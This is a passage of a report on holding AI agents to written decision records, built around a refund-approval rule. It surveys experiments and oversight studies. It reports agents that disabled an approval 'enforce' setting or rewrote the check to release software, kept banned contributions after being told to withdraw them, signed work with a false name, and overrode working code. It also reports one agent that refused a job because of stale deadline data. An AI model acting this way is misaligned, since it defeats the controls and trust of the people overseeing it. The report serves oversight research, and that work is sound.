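- **Retention:** The agent had to shrink a store of records to below its size limit. Deleting everything the instructions allowed was not enough, and the remaining records were under a legal hold.
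- **Release:** The agent had to put a new version of some software into use, but the release manager had not issued the required approval.
- **Sharing:** The agent had to send a partner a customer list that included people whose details the privacy policy did not clear for sharing.

In each task, the agent could comply by stopping early and reporting why. A program checked the final state of the files and databases to see whether the agent had complied.

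Two of the six conditions had no user. In the other four, a scripted user replied whenever the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. The table shows the percentage of runs with a violation. Each condition had 144 runs across three open-weight models and 48 runs of a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Condition | Open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no persistence instruction | 38.9 | 0 |
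| No user, persistence instruction | 68.8 | 27.1 |
| Persistence, silent user | 47.2 | 16.7 |
| Persistence, user who tells the agent to continue | 48.6 | 6.2 |
| Persistence, user who says they trust the agent | 65.3 | 6.2 |
| Persistence, user who asks for reasons | 41.7 | 2.1 |

The persistence instruction increased violations in all four models. Companies still have a good reason to use it, because on a set of hard optimisation problems it raised the share of runs in which the open-weight models submitted a valid solution from 60 to 79 percent.

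In Lee and colleagues' tests of open-weight models, violations were 22 points lower with a silent user than with no user, and another 6 points lower when the user asked for reasons. The 6-point difference is small enough to be chance. This complicates their conclusion that a questioning user makes the agent safer and a quiet one does not. The harness also added an approval step to all four conditions with a user, holding the agent's first change to a file or database until the user replied. This step did not block violations, but the pause may have made agents more careful.

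The comparison between the questioning and trusting users is more reliable because both had the approval step. The difference was 24 points, so telling an agent "I trust you" may undo most of the benefit of being present. It didn't seem to harm Luna, however, and the effect depended on the task. In the retention task, the open-weight models broke the rule in 67 percent of runs with the trusting user and 21 percent with the questioning one. In the sharing task, they broke it in 33 percent of runs with either user.

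The release task is the most like ADR 14, since in both a required approval is missing. Luna never broke the approval rule in any condition. The open-weight models broke it in 98 percent of runs when left alone with the persistence instruction, and in 71 percent when the user asked for reasons. Some agents opened a settings file that said only the release manager could change the "enforce" setting, then switched that setting off and released the software, and one agent rewrote the check itself.

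A real reviewer might do better or worse than the scripted one. The scripted reviewer asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, but it gave no information about the task and approved the work whatever the agent answered. A person could have read the answer and refused approval, but might also stop asking after the twentieth step. Because the questions were generic, a harness could send them automatically, although agents might respond differently if they knew this.

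### A running record of reasons

Lee and colleagues also added an instruction meant to help when no user is available. It told the agent to keep notes in a file during the work, recording what it was doing, why, and what each decision was based on ("the file, tool result, or instruction you're relying on"). These notes are a different kind of decision record from an ADR, because the agent writes them as it works and nobody approves them.

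They tested the instruction on three models, including Luna, with the persistence instruction in place. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation. The middle figure for Gemma 4 31B is calculated from the published total.

| Model | No user | No user, running record | Questioning user, no running record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.9 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.2 | 54.2 | 39.6 |
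| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| All three | 51.4 | 35.4 | 25.0 |

On average, one added sentence had about 60 percent of the questioning user's effect, without taking anyone's time. It worked as well as the user for Luna but had no effect for gpt-oss-20b, even though that model wrote the notes in all 48 runs. A company that checked only whether the file existed would have counted those runs as successes.

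The instruction may work by making the agent look for a basis before it acts and notice that it has none. But an agent can also write down the user's request as its basis and go ahead, so the notes don't force it to comply. Lee and colleagues did not test which of these happened. They also tried three wordings and chose the one with the strongest result, so the effect could be somewhat smaller in a new test, although the three did not differ significantly.

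A running record seems most useful when the user pays least attention. In a further test of the retention task with Gemma and gpt-oss-20b, it reduced violations from 66 to 31 percent with the trusting user and from 12 to 6 percent with the questioning one. In the refund case, the accountant could also see from the notes what the agent had relied on for each payment, though she would still need the bank's log to check the notes.

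### Feedback that names the broken rule

Many open-source projects have rules about contributions written with AI. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, built a benchmark called RepoComplianceBench from 106 real issues in 49 such projects. It covers four kinds of rule:

- **Disclosure:** The agent must say that AI helped with the work.
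- **Verification:** The agent must run certain checks before it submits the work.
- **Refusal:** The project bans AI contributions, so the agent must decline.
- **Handoff:** The agent must leave a particular step to a human.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and with GPT-5.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the harness didn't load the rule automatically and nobody mentioned it, agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5 percent). Of the 248 violations in unaided runs, 242 happened without the agent opening that file, so it had no chance to interpret the rule.

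Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies. Two were given before the work, in a file that the harness loads. One was a one-sentence reminder to follow the project's AI policy, and the other quoted the rule word for word. The third was a single message, sent only if the finished work broke the rule, that named the exact clause and asked the agent to fix the problem. The table shows the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents. The last column includes runs that complied without feedback.

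| Rule | Unaided | Reminder | Quotation | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Verification | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Refusal | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Handoff | 0% | No estimate | No estimate | 0–33% |

In the paper's results, reminders and quotations helped some agents with disclosure but hardly changed verification, although according to the abstract they improved both. Feedback was much more effective, correcting 58 of 62 failures to verify and 64 of 86 failures to disclose across the four agents. Many of the remaining disclosure failures were false statements, such as GPT-5.3-Codex signing its work as "Claude".

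Feedback corrected only 13 of the 117 cases in which agents failed to refuse and 3 of the 37 in which they failed to hand off. In all 30 cases, GPT-5.5 kept its banned contribution even after a message quoted the ban and asked it to withdraw. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it.

That explanation fits the feedback results, since the agents had already finished the work, but not the quotations, which were available before the agents had done anything to undo. They still refused in only 3 of 116 runs. A better explanation for both may be that a rule in the project's files ranks below the user's request, as it seemed to in *Unfinished-Bench*. Yang and colleagues also suggest that stronger models resist more, because GPT-5.5 withdrew in 0 of 30 cases and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30. Chance could easily produce that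 difference, and GPT-5.5 was the only model that refused after a quotation.

The feedback in this experiment was always correct, so the results are an upper limit on what one round of review can do. Real reviewers miss some violations and flag some work that complies, and an agent that acts on a mistaken flag could damage correct work.

ADR 14 is a handoff rule because it requires the agent to leave the approval to a person. These results are discouraging for it, though each agent had at most ten handoff runs. An agent can withdraw a contribution to a software project before anyone accepts it, but it can't withdraw a payment, so feedback on refunds has to arrive before the transfer, as the payment tool's refusal message does.

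### How people review in practice

The case for runtime review usually assumes an attentive reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe, but the difference between the two rates suggests that users examine a plan much more critically than a single command.

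Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces these prompts.

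*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved some type of action without a close look. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the harness approve actions automatically. Automatic approval may become more common as users gain experience. Lee and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which new users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for experienced users.

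*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched agents work, and put their effort into planning with the agent beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. During review, many treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. This is risky because Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their own plans.

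Even people who review an agent's work can miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect. The defective code still passed the automatic checks, although the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

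A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one in which the checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a reviewer may be less alert to an error after an agent has paid hundreds of refunds correctly.

### A program as the reviewer

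Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks each risky action. This classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad action. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, and its performance didn't decline over a session.

Real cases are harder for the classifier than planted ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. In the refund queue, such a reviewer could, like the agent, mistake the manager's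 order for a sign-off. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews any action that would cross the boundary of a restricted environment. OpenAI reports that the reviewing agent approves about 99 percent of the actions it reviews and that sessions stop for a human about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

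### Planning, approving or both

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closest to directly comparing rules written in advance with live approval. In this randomised study, some participants approved an agent's actions as they came up, and others wrote a permission policy beforehand. In the initial sample of 94 people, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than live approval. Only 16 of those people wrote policies, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points, but the main analysis gave a similar result.

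This is evidence against relying on rules that ordinary users write for themselves. Such rules probably fall short because it is hard to foresee what an agent might try. A finance director who tests her rule on a simulated queue should do better. Live approval was also unsafe, since participants who used it approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared users' involvement in planning with their involvement in execution. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action before it happened, some could do both and some could do neither. The table shows the average share of tasks completed correctly.

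| | Agent acts alone | Person reviews each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan used as written | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these averages differed significantly, but individual tasks showed effects in opposite directions. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and 10 to 13 percent succeeded when they could edit it. In an alarm-setting task, the plan was already correct, and letting people edit it reduced success from about 92 to 78 percent. In a travel task, the plan was correct but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary, and reviewing each action raised success from about 5 to 22 percent.

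Involvement at each stage therefore helped when the agent's mistake was at that stage. However, people were poor at judging which plans needed attention. On the three tasks with flawed plans, at most 27 percent of any group correctly judged whether the plan would work. Taking part in both stages also increased people's mental workload. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model by late 2026, so the success rates themselves are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

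### What 1,000 refunds would cost

A simple formula helps to compare these arrangements. The expected number of breaches is

B = N × c × v × m

where N is the number of refund tasks, c is the share in which the task conflicts with the rule, v is the share of those in which the agent breaks the rule, and m is the share of breaches that the reviewer misses. The values below combine experimental results with guesses:

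- **Tasks and conflicts:** There are 1,000 tasks, and the rule conflicts with 10 percent of them, as in the earlier queue where four of forty requests were above the limit.
- **Violations:** The agent breaks the rule in 35.7 percent of conflicts if the rule is only in a document, and in 3.3 percent if the request states it. These are the *Unfinished-Bench* rates for tasks about money, with the persistence instruction.
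- **Quick approval:** The reviewer misses 95 percent of breaches, like Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts. Each approval takes 20 seconds, which is a guess.
- **Automatic review:** The program misses 17 percent and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of permitted payments, like Anthropic's classifier. A person spends three minutes on each block.
- **Careful checking:** The reviewer misses 10 percent and takes three minutes per refund. Both figures are guesses.

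With the rule in a document and quick approval, for instance, B = 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.357 × 0.95, or about 34.

| Where the rule is | Review | Expected breaches | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | None | 35.7 | 0 |
| Document | Quick approval of every refund | 33.9 | 5.6 |
| Document | Automatic review | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Document | Careful check of every refund | 3.6 | 50 |
| Document | Careful check of large refunds only | 3.6 | 5 |
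| Request | None | 3.3 | 0 |
| Request | Careful check of large refunds only | 0.3 | 5 |

On these assumptions, quick approval is close to useless, because it takes about three hours of work for each breach it prevents. Moving the rule from the document into the request prevents 32 breaches and takes no reviewer time. Careful checking works well, but most of the 50 hours go on small refunds that can't break the rule. Checking only the large refunds has the same effect in a tenth of the time. That requires software that can identify them, and for ADR 14 the same software could block unapproved payments. Selective checking makes more sense for rules where a program can find the risky cases but can't judge them.

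The agent's violation rate changes the result most. GLM 5.3 broke document rules in about 1 percent of runs, which would mean one breach in 1,000 refunds without review. A model that breaks them in 90 percent of conflicts would commit 90 breaches. The director would learn this rate from her simulated runs before she assigns any reviewers. The conflict rate mainly affects how much review time it takes to catch each breach. If only 1 percent of refunds were large instead of 10 percent, there would be a tenth as many breaches to catch, but checking every refund would still take 50 hours.

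The formula wrongly treats the agent's conduct and the reviewer's as independent. In the experiment with scripted users, what the user said affected how often the agent broke the rule. A reviewer who approves everything with friendly comments could raise v while doing little to reduce m.

An agent that meets a refusal can also try again. If a reviewer misses 17 percent of attempts, independently each time, an agent that makes up to three attempts will get a forbidden payment through with probability

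1 − (1 − 0.17)³ ≈ 0.43

and automatic review would then let through about 15 breaches instead of 6. Auto mode limits this risk by returning control to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In the refund queue, the harness could do so after the first.

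## When to keep, amend or drop a decision

A gate can hold an agent to ADR 14 even after the rule has stopped making sense. If a new consumer law gives the company three days to pay refunds and the approver has a two-week backlog, an agent that follows the record will miss the legal deadline.

### Agents that follow an outdated file

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the existing code disagreed. In some, the file specified print for progress messages while every module used logging. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project, twice with the files as they stood and twice with one extra sentence in the user's own instruction file. The extra sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code"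 when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency.

Each feature involved four or five choices between the two conventions. The 16 kinds of convention appeared in both directions, so a model's general tendency to use logging rather than print can't explain the results.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
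| Claude Code runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex runs that reported the conflict | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Without the sentence, 90.1 percent of choices followed the stale file. Claude Code almost always told the user about the conflict but followed the file anyway. Codex sometimes changed working modules to match the file, after which the project's original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

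Xu and Wu explain this by the rank of the two sources. The harness delivers the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which ranks lower. The results fit this explanation, but the added sentence may also have helped by describing the exact conflict the agents would meet.

The remedy could mislead an agent when a team has adopted a new rule but hasn't yet changed its old code. Xu and Wu knew that the file was outdated because they had built the projects that way, but an agent sees only that the file and the code disagree. Zhu and colleagues tested a case where the code was outdated and the written rule was correct. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence would probably have copied the old pattern.

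### Rules that were never true of the code

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* checked 41,090 claims about where files and folders are, taken from context files in 3,346 open-source projects. An estimated 2.2 percent were wrong, and slightly more than half of those had been wrong from the start. Developers fixed 61 percent of the claims that were correct at first but later went stale, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The stale claims they didn't fix had been out of date for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

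The import rules in the study were much less accurate, with 18 percent already broken when written. In 26 of those 33 cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file, so nobody had disobeyed the rule and the team had written down the design it wanted. One such rule banned a user-interface library that the team was removing, while 132 imports of it remained. An agent told to follow existing code would see 132 examples and add another. The study recommends stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

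For the refund rule, following existing practice would be worse. If employees paid thirty large refunds without approval last year, an agent told to follow precedent would pay the thirty-first. Those breaches wouldn't make the limit wrong, but the facts behind it can change, so a quarterly review should check them. ADR 14 lists several under "Context", including that the bank cannot recall a transfer and that the approver can review about twenty requests a day.

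### Lessons that nobody retires

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* studies one repository of notes, job applications and deadlines that three agent tools edited daily for six weeks. The owner logged 118 agent failures and their fixes. Stale documentation was the largest category, with 48 failures, but 35 of them came from one day of auditing.

The owner's policy was to turn every repeatable mistake into a rule or an automatic check. Total rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. The owner then cut it to 11,877 words, but three weeks later it had grown to 15,122. Because of a size limit on the main rules file, much of the text ended up in other files.

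One of the automatic checks blocked dangerous commands by matching text, so it also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command. It also missed a destructive command when an extra option came before the part it looked for. It was still worth having, because in the recorded sessions it stopped 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four attempts to overwrite the shared history by force.

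The owner tested which lessons still mattered by replaying five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without. Only one failure recurred: without an automatic check, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs. With the check, it left none in the two runs it finished. In three other tasks, the failure didn't appear with or without the fix. This is weak evidence that newer models no longer make these mistakes, because only one of those three tasks both removed a written rule and reached the situation the rule was for.

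The fifth task failed because a sound rule relied on out-of-date information. The rule told the agent to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The test copy contained an old list of deadlines, while the computer's clock showed a later date, and the agent declined the job in all six runs.

The study recommends recording which model made each lesson necessary and setting a date to test it again. All thirty replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so there is little reason to skip the new test. But the method suits lessons about a model's bad habits better than it suits ADR 14. If an agent holds large refunds in ten test runs without the rule, the company has learned only how that model behaved in those runs. It still needs the rule for its employees and for later models.

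Asking a model to search for stale statements is only a partial substitute. The best of three models found about half of 47 known stale statements in a single audit, and all nine audits run across the three models missed the same 12. At least 93 percent of what each audit reported was correct, so the findings are worth reading, but an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the records are current.

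### Bold and cautious agents

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied how often an agent should rethink its plan. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. They varied how quickly the world changed and how often the agent reconsidered. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity.

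Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, because the cautious agents spent time on deliberation that rarely changed anything. When the world changed fast, cautious agents did better, since a bold agent might keep heading for a hole that had already disappeared.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complicated Tileworld, with 14 levels of commitment and 11 speeds of change. The most committed agent outscored the least committed one at every speed, though at the slowest and fastest speeds the difference could be due to chance. The advantage was largest at the speeds in between. In a slow world, few new options turn up, so ignoring them saves little. In a very fast one, the agent completes only a few tasks, and each missed opportunity matters more.

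Deliberating puts an agent in Tileworld at a disadvantage because the world changes while it thinks. A language model can reread ADR 14 in seconds, so the delay matters little. But each time it reconsiders, it has another chance to decide that an exception applies, a risk that Tileworld doesn't include. The research-grant agent in *Unfinished-Bench* broke its rule this way.

The lesson about speed carries over if the company applies it to each part of the decision separately. Orders and customer messages change by the minute, so the agent should check them again for every refund. The bank's terms and the approver's workload change over months, so nothing that happens between two refunds on the same afternoon is likely to affect whether the limit should be 500 dollars.

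### Why a settled intention should resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that plans help people because they settle questions in advance. People have limited time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Someone who has decided to fly on Tuesday can book a hotel, and a colleague can arrange a meeting. If the traveler reopened the decision whenever something new occurred to her, neither of them could rely on it.

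An intention should have some inertia without being irrevocable. On Bratman's view, we should mainly assess a person's habit of reconsidering or not reconsidering, judging it by how well it serves her over time. A good habit will sometimes lead her to keep a plan that she would have changed had she stopped to think. That is acceptable if stopping to think every time would be worse for her overall.

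Pollack's experiments grew out of joint work with Bratman and David Israel that turned this into a software design. In that design, the agent filters out new options that conflict with its existing plans, unless an option is important enough to trigger a predefined override. The override is the important part for oversight. In ADR 14, it is the clause that lets the finance director waive the rule for a named order. The agent can request a waiver but can't decide for itself that one is warranted.

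Bratman wrote about people who make their own plans, whereas an agent under ADR 14 follows someone else's plan. This strengthens the case for inertia, because the accountant, the approver and the manager have arranged their work around a limit the agent didn't set.

### Settling before the evidence is in

Inertia is harmful when an agent settles on the wrong thing. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of settling inside a model. They gave 100 research questions to an agent running on Llama-3.1-70B, an old open-weight model, and ran each question ten times. For each question, they compared the model's activations at the fourth step across the ten runs. When the activations were more alike, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35).

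Runs that had retrieved the same documents had similar activations and behaved similarly, which explains much of this. More important for oversight, stability didn't indicate correctness. On 21 questions the agent was mostly wrong but usually gave the same answer, and its activations were about as similar as on the questions it got right. A finance director who sees an agent treat the same refund identically ten times therefore can't tell from this consistency whether the decision is right.

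Mehta and Datta then tried a prompt at the third step that told the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy. Behaviour varied 28 percent less than with a neutral text of the same length, but the reduction compared with the ordinary agent wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy was 90.8 percent with the prompt and 92.3 percent for the ordinary agent, so there was no sign of a benefit. They advise against using such prompts generally, because the prompts can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

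The title slightly overstates the result, since Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its mind. Their warning is still sensible, and it suggests how to write a refund agent's instructions. "Do not pay more than 500 dollars without approval" sets a limit but lets the agent revise its view of the facts in each case. "Decide on an approach and stick to it" sets no limit and discourages such revision, so an agent might keep treating a customer as double-charged long after the bank records show only one payment.

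### Lakens's reasons for leaving a plan

Scientists have had to work out when it is acceptable to depart from a written commitment. In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Daniël Lakens describes five situations in which researchers may deviate from their plan. Each time, he would have them evaluate how the deviation affects the severity of the test, in Mayo's sense, which it can lower or raise, and the validity of the inference, which it can improve.

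The occasions translate fairly directly into refunds:

| Occasion | In the refund case | A reasonable change |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A flood closes the office and neither approver can sign | Name a temporary third approver |
| Error in the plan | The record has 5,000 dollars where the director meant 500 | Correct the figure |
| Missing information | A customer paid in euros and the record gives no exchange rate | Specify the rate |
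| Failed assumption | A product recall brings 200 large refunds a day, and the approver can review 20 | Approve recalled products in batches |
| False background belief | The bank starts to allow recalls within 24 hours | Consider a higher limit |

For a payment rule, severity corresponds to how likely the rule is to stop an improper payment, and validity corresponds to whether the company owes a payment that passes the rule. Specifying an exchange rate improves validity without lowering severity. Raising the limit lowers severity, so it needs a compensating reason, such as the new chance to get money back. Batch approval also lowers severity, unless someone checks each order against the list of recalled products.

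A manager's wish for an empty queue by evening isn't one of the listed reasons to amend or drop a decision. The finance director foresaw deadlines when she wrote ADR 14 and gave the rule priority over them, so a deadline is not new information. Paying early to meet one would make improper payments easier without making approvals more meaningful.

### An amendment procedure for ADR 14

Only the owner, here the finance director, may change the record. Agents, managers and accountants may propose changes. Similarly, in the repository described in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, agents could add log entries freely, but any edit to a rule needed the owner's explicit approval.

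The case for changing a decision should rest on facts that someone other than the requester can check. As an invented example, suppose an overseer is considering whether to let an AI agent issue refunds of up to 800 dollars without approval, instead of 500. Last quarter, the approver reviewed 120 refunds between those amounts and rejected three, which averaged 650 dollars. The reviews took three minutes each, or six hours in all. At 50 dollars an hour, they cost 300 dollars and saved 1,950. The overseer should therefore keep the 500-dollar limit, even though the approver passed 97.5 percent of the requests. This calculation leaves out the extra doubtful claims that might arrive once customers learned of a higher limit.

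Meanwhile, the agent continues to follow the record in force. It pays refunds that the record clearly permits, holds the others and reports the conflict. The instruction has to tell the agent to hold refunds as well as report conflicts, because Claude Code reported almost every conflict in Xu and Wu's experiment but went ahead anyway. Holding can also do harm, as with the three-day law, so the record should name someone who must decide within one working day.

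**How she logs it.** She writes a new dated record and leaves the old one in place, as with any superseded ADR. For the recall, it might look like this:

> **ADR 22: Refunds for recalled kettles**  
> **Status:** The finance director accepted this record on 14 September 2026. It adds an exception to ADR 14 and expires on 31 October 2026.  
> **Reason:** ADR 14 was written for about twenty large refunds a day. The recall has brought about 200.  
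> **Change:** The refund approver may sign one approval for a list of orders and amounts, after an accountant has matched every order to a recalled serial number.  
> **Open cases:** This exception applies only to refunds that the company pays after the acceptance date. ADR 14 still applies in full to earlier payments.

She should change the payment gate and the agent's rules file in the same step. Developers in the study of context files usually either corrected a stale claim when they changed the code or left it for weeks. Any agent already at work should start a new session, since its context window may still contain the old text.

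Temporary exceptions need an expiry date because they tend to outlast the reasons for them. The company also should not rely on people to report their own departures from a rule. *Comparing dream to reality* found that, of 25 psychology studies that had departed from their registered plans, only one disclosed every departure.

### Telling an amendment from a reinterpretation

An agent that wants to pay can also cite an unforeseen event or a failed assumption, so a good reason isn't enough to tell an amendment from an excuse. Rubin raises the same difficulty for scientists with an example from Mayo and Cox. A researcher plans one regression and switches to another that uses logarithms. Mayo and Cox think she needs a correction if she switched to get a more significant result, but not if she switched because the data fit the second model better. Rubin asks what happens when both reasons apply.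 The judgement then depends on her motive, which readers can't see.

Nobody can see an agent's motive, so a usable test has to rely on the log alone. A payment passes if, when it was made, a dated record from someone with authority already permitted it, which means the company applied or changed its rule openly. Any other payment was a breach, however well the agent argued for it.

| What happened | Verdict |
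|---|---|
| The agent counts the manager's order as a sign-off and pays 900 dollars | Reinterpretation |
| The agent changes the limit in the record to 1,000 dollars, then pays | Breach, because the agent doesn't own the record |
| The director signs a waiver for the order at 4:50, and the agent pays at 4:55 | Open exception |
| The agent pays at 4:55, and the director signs a waiver the next morning | Breach |
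| The director raises the limit for everyone on Monday, and the agent pays on Tuesday | Amendment |

The waiver and the higher limit both pass the test, but the director should treat them separately. *Update your preregistration*, guidance from the research archive PsychArchives, lets researchers file a new version with a new date until they have access to the data, and the old version stays on record. After that, they report any change as a deviation. Similarly, once a particular customer is waiting for 900 dollars, the director can make an exception for that customer, but she should not rewrite the general rule to fit the case.

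Some cases will remain unclear, such as a refund of 480 euros before anyone has specified an exchange rate. If two careful readers disagree about whether the record permits a payment, the wording is at fault and the director should decide. An agent that holds the refund and asks her has done nothing wrong on either reading.

The test also doesn't distinguish wise exceptions from foolish ones. A director who gives in to every manager who asks will still pass it. The log will at least show how often she gives in. If she signs ten waivers a week, her real limit is higher than 500 dollars, and she needs either to record a higher limit or to refuse more requests.
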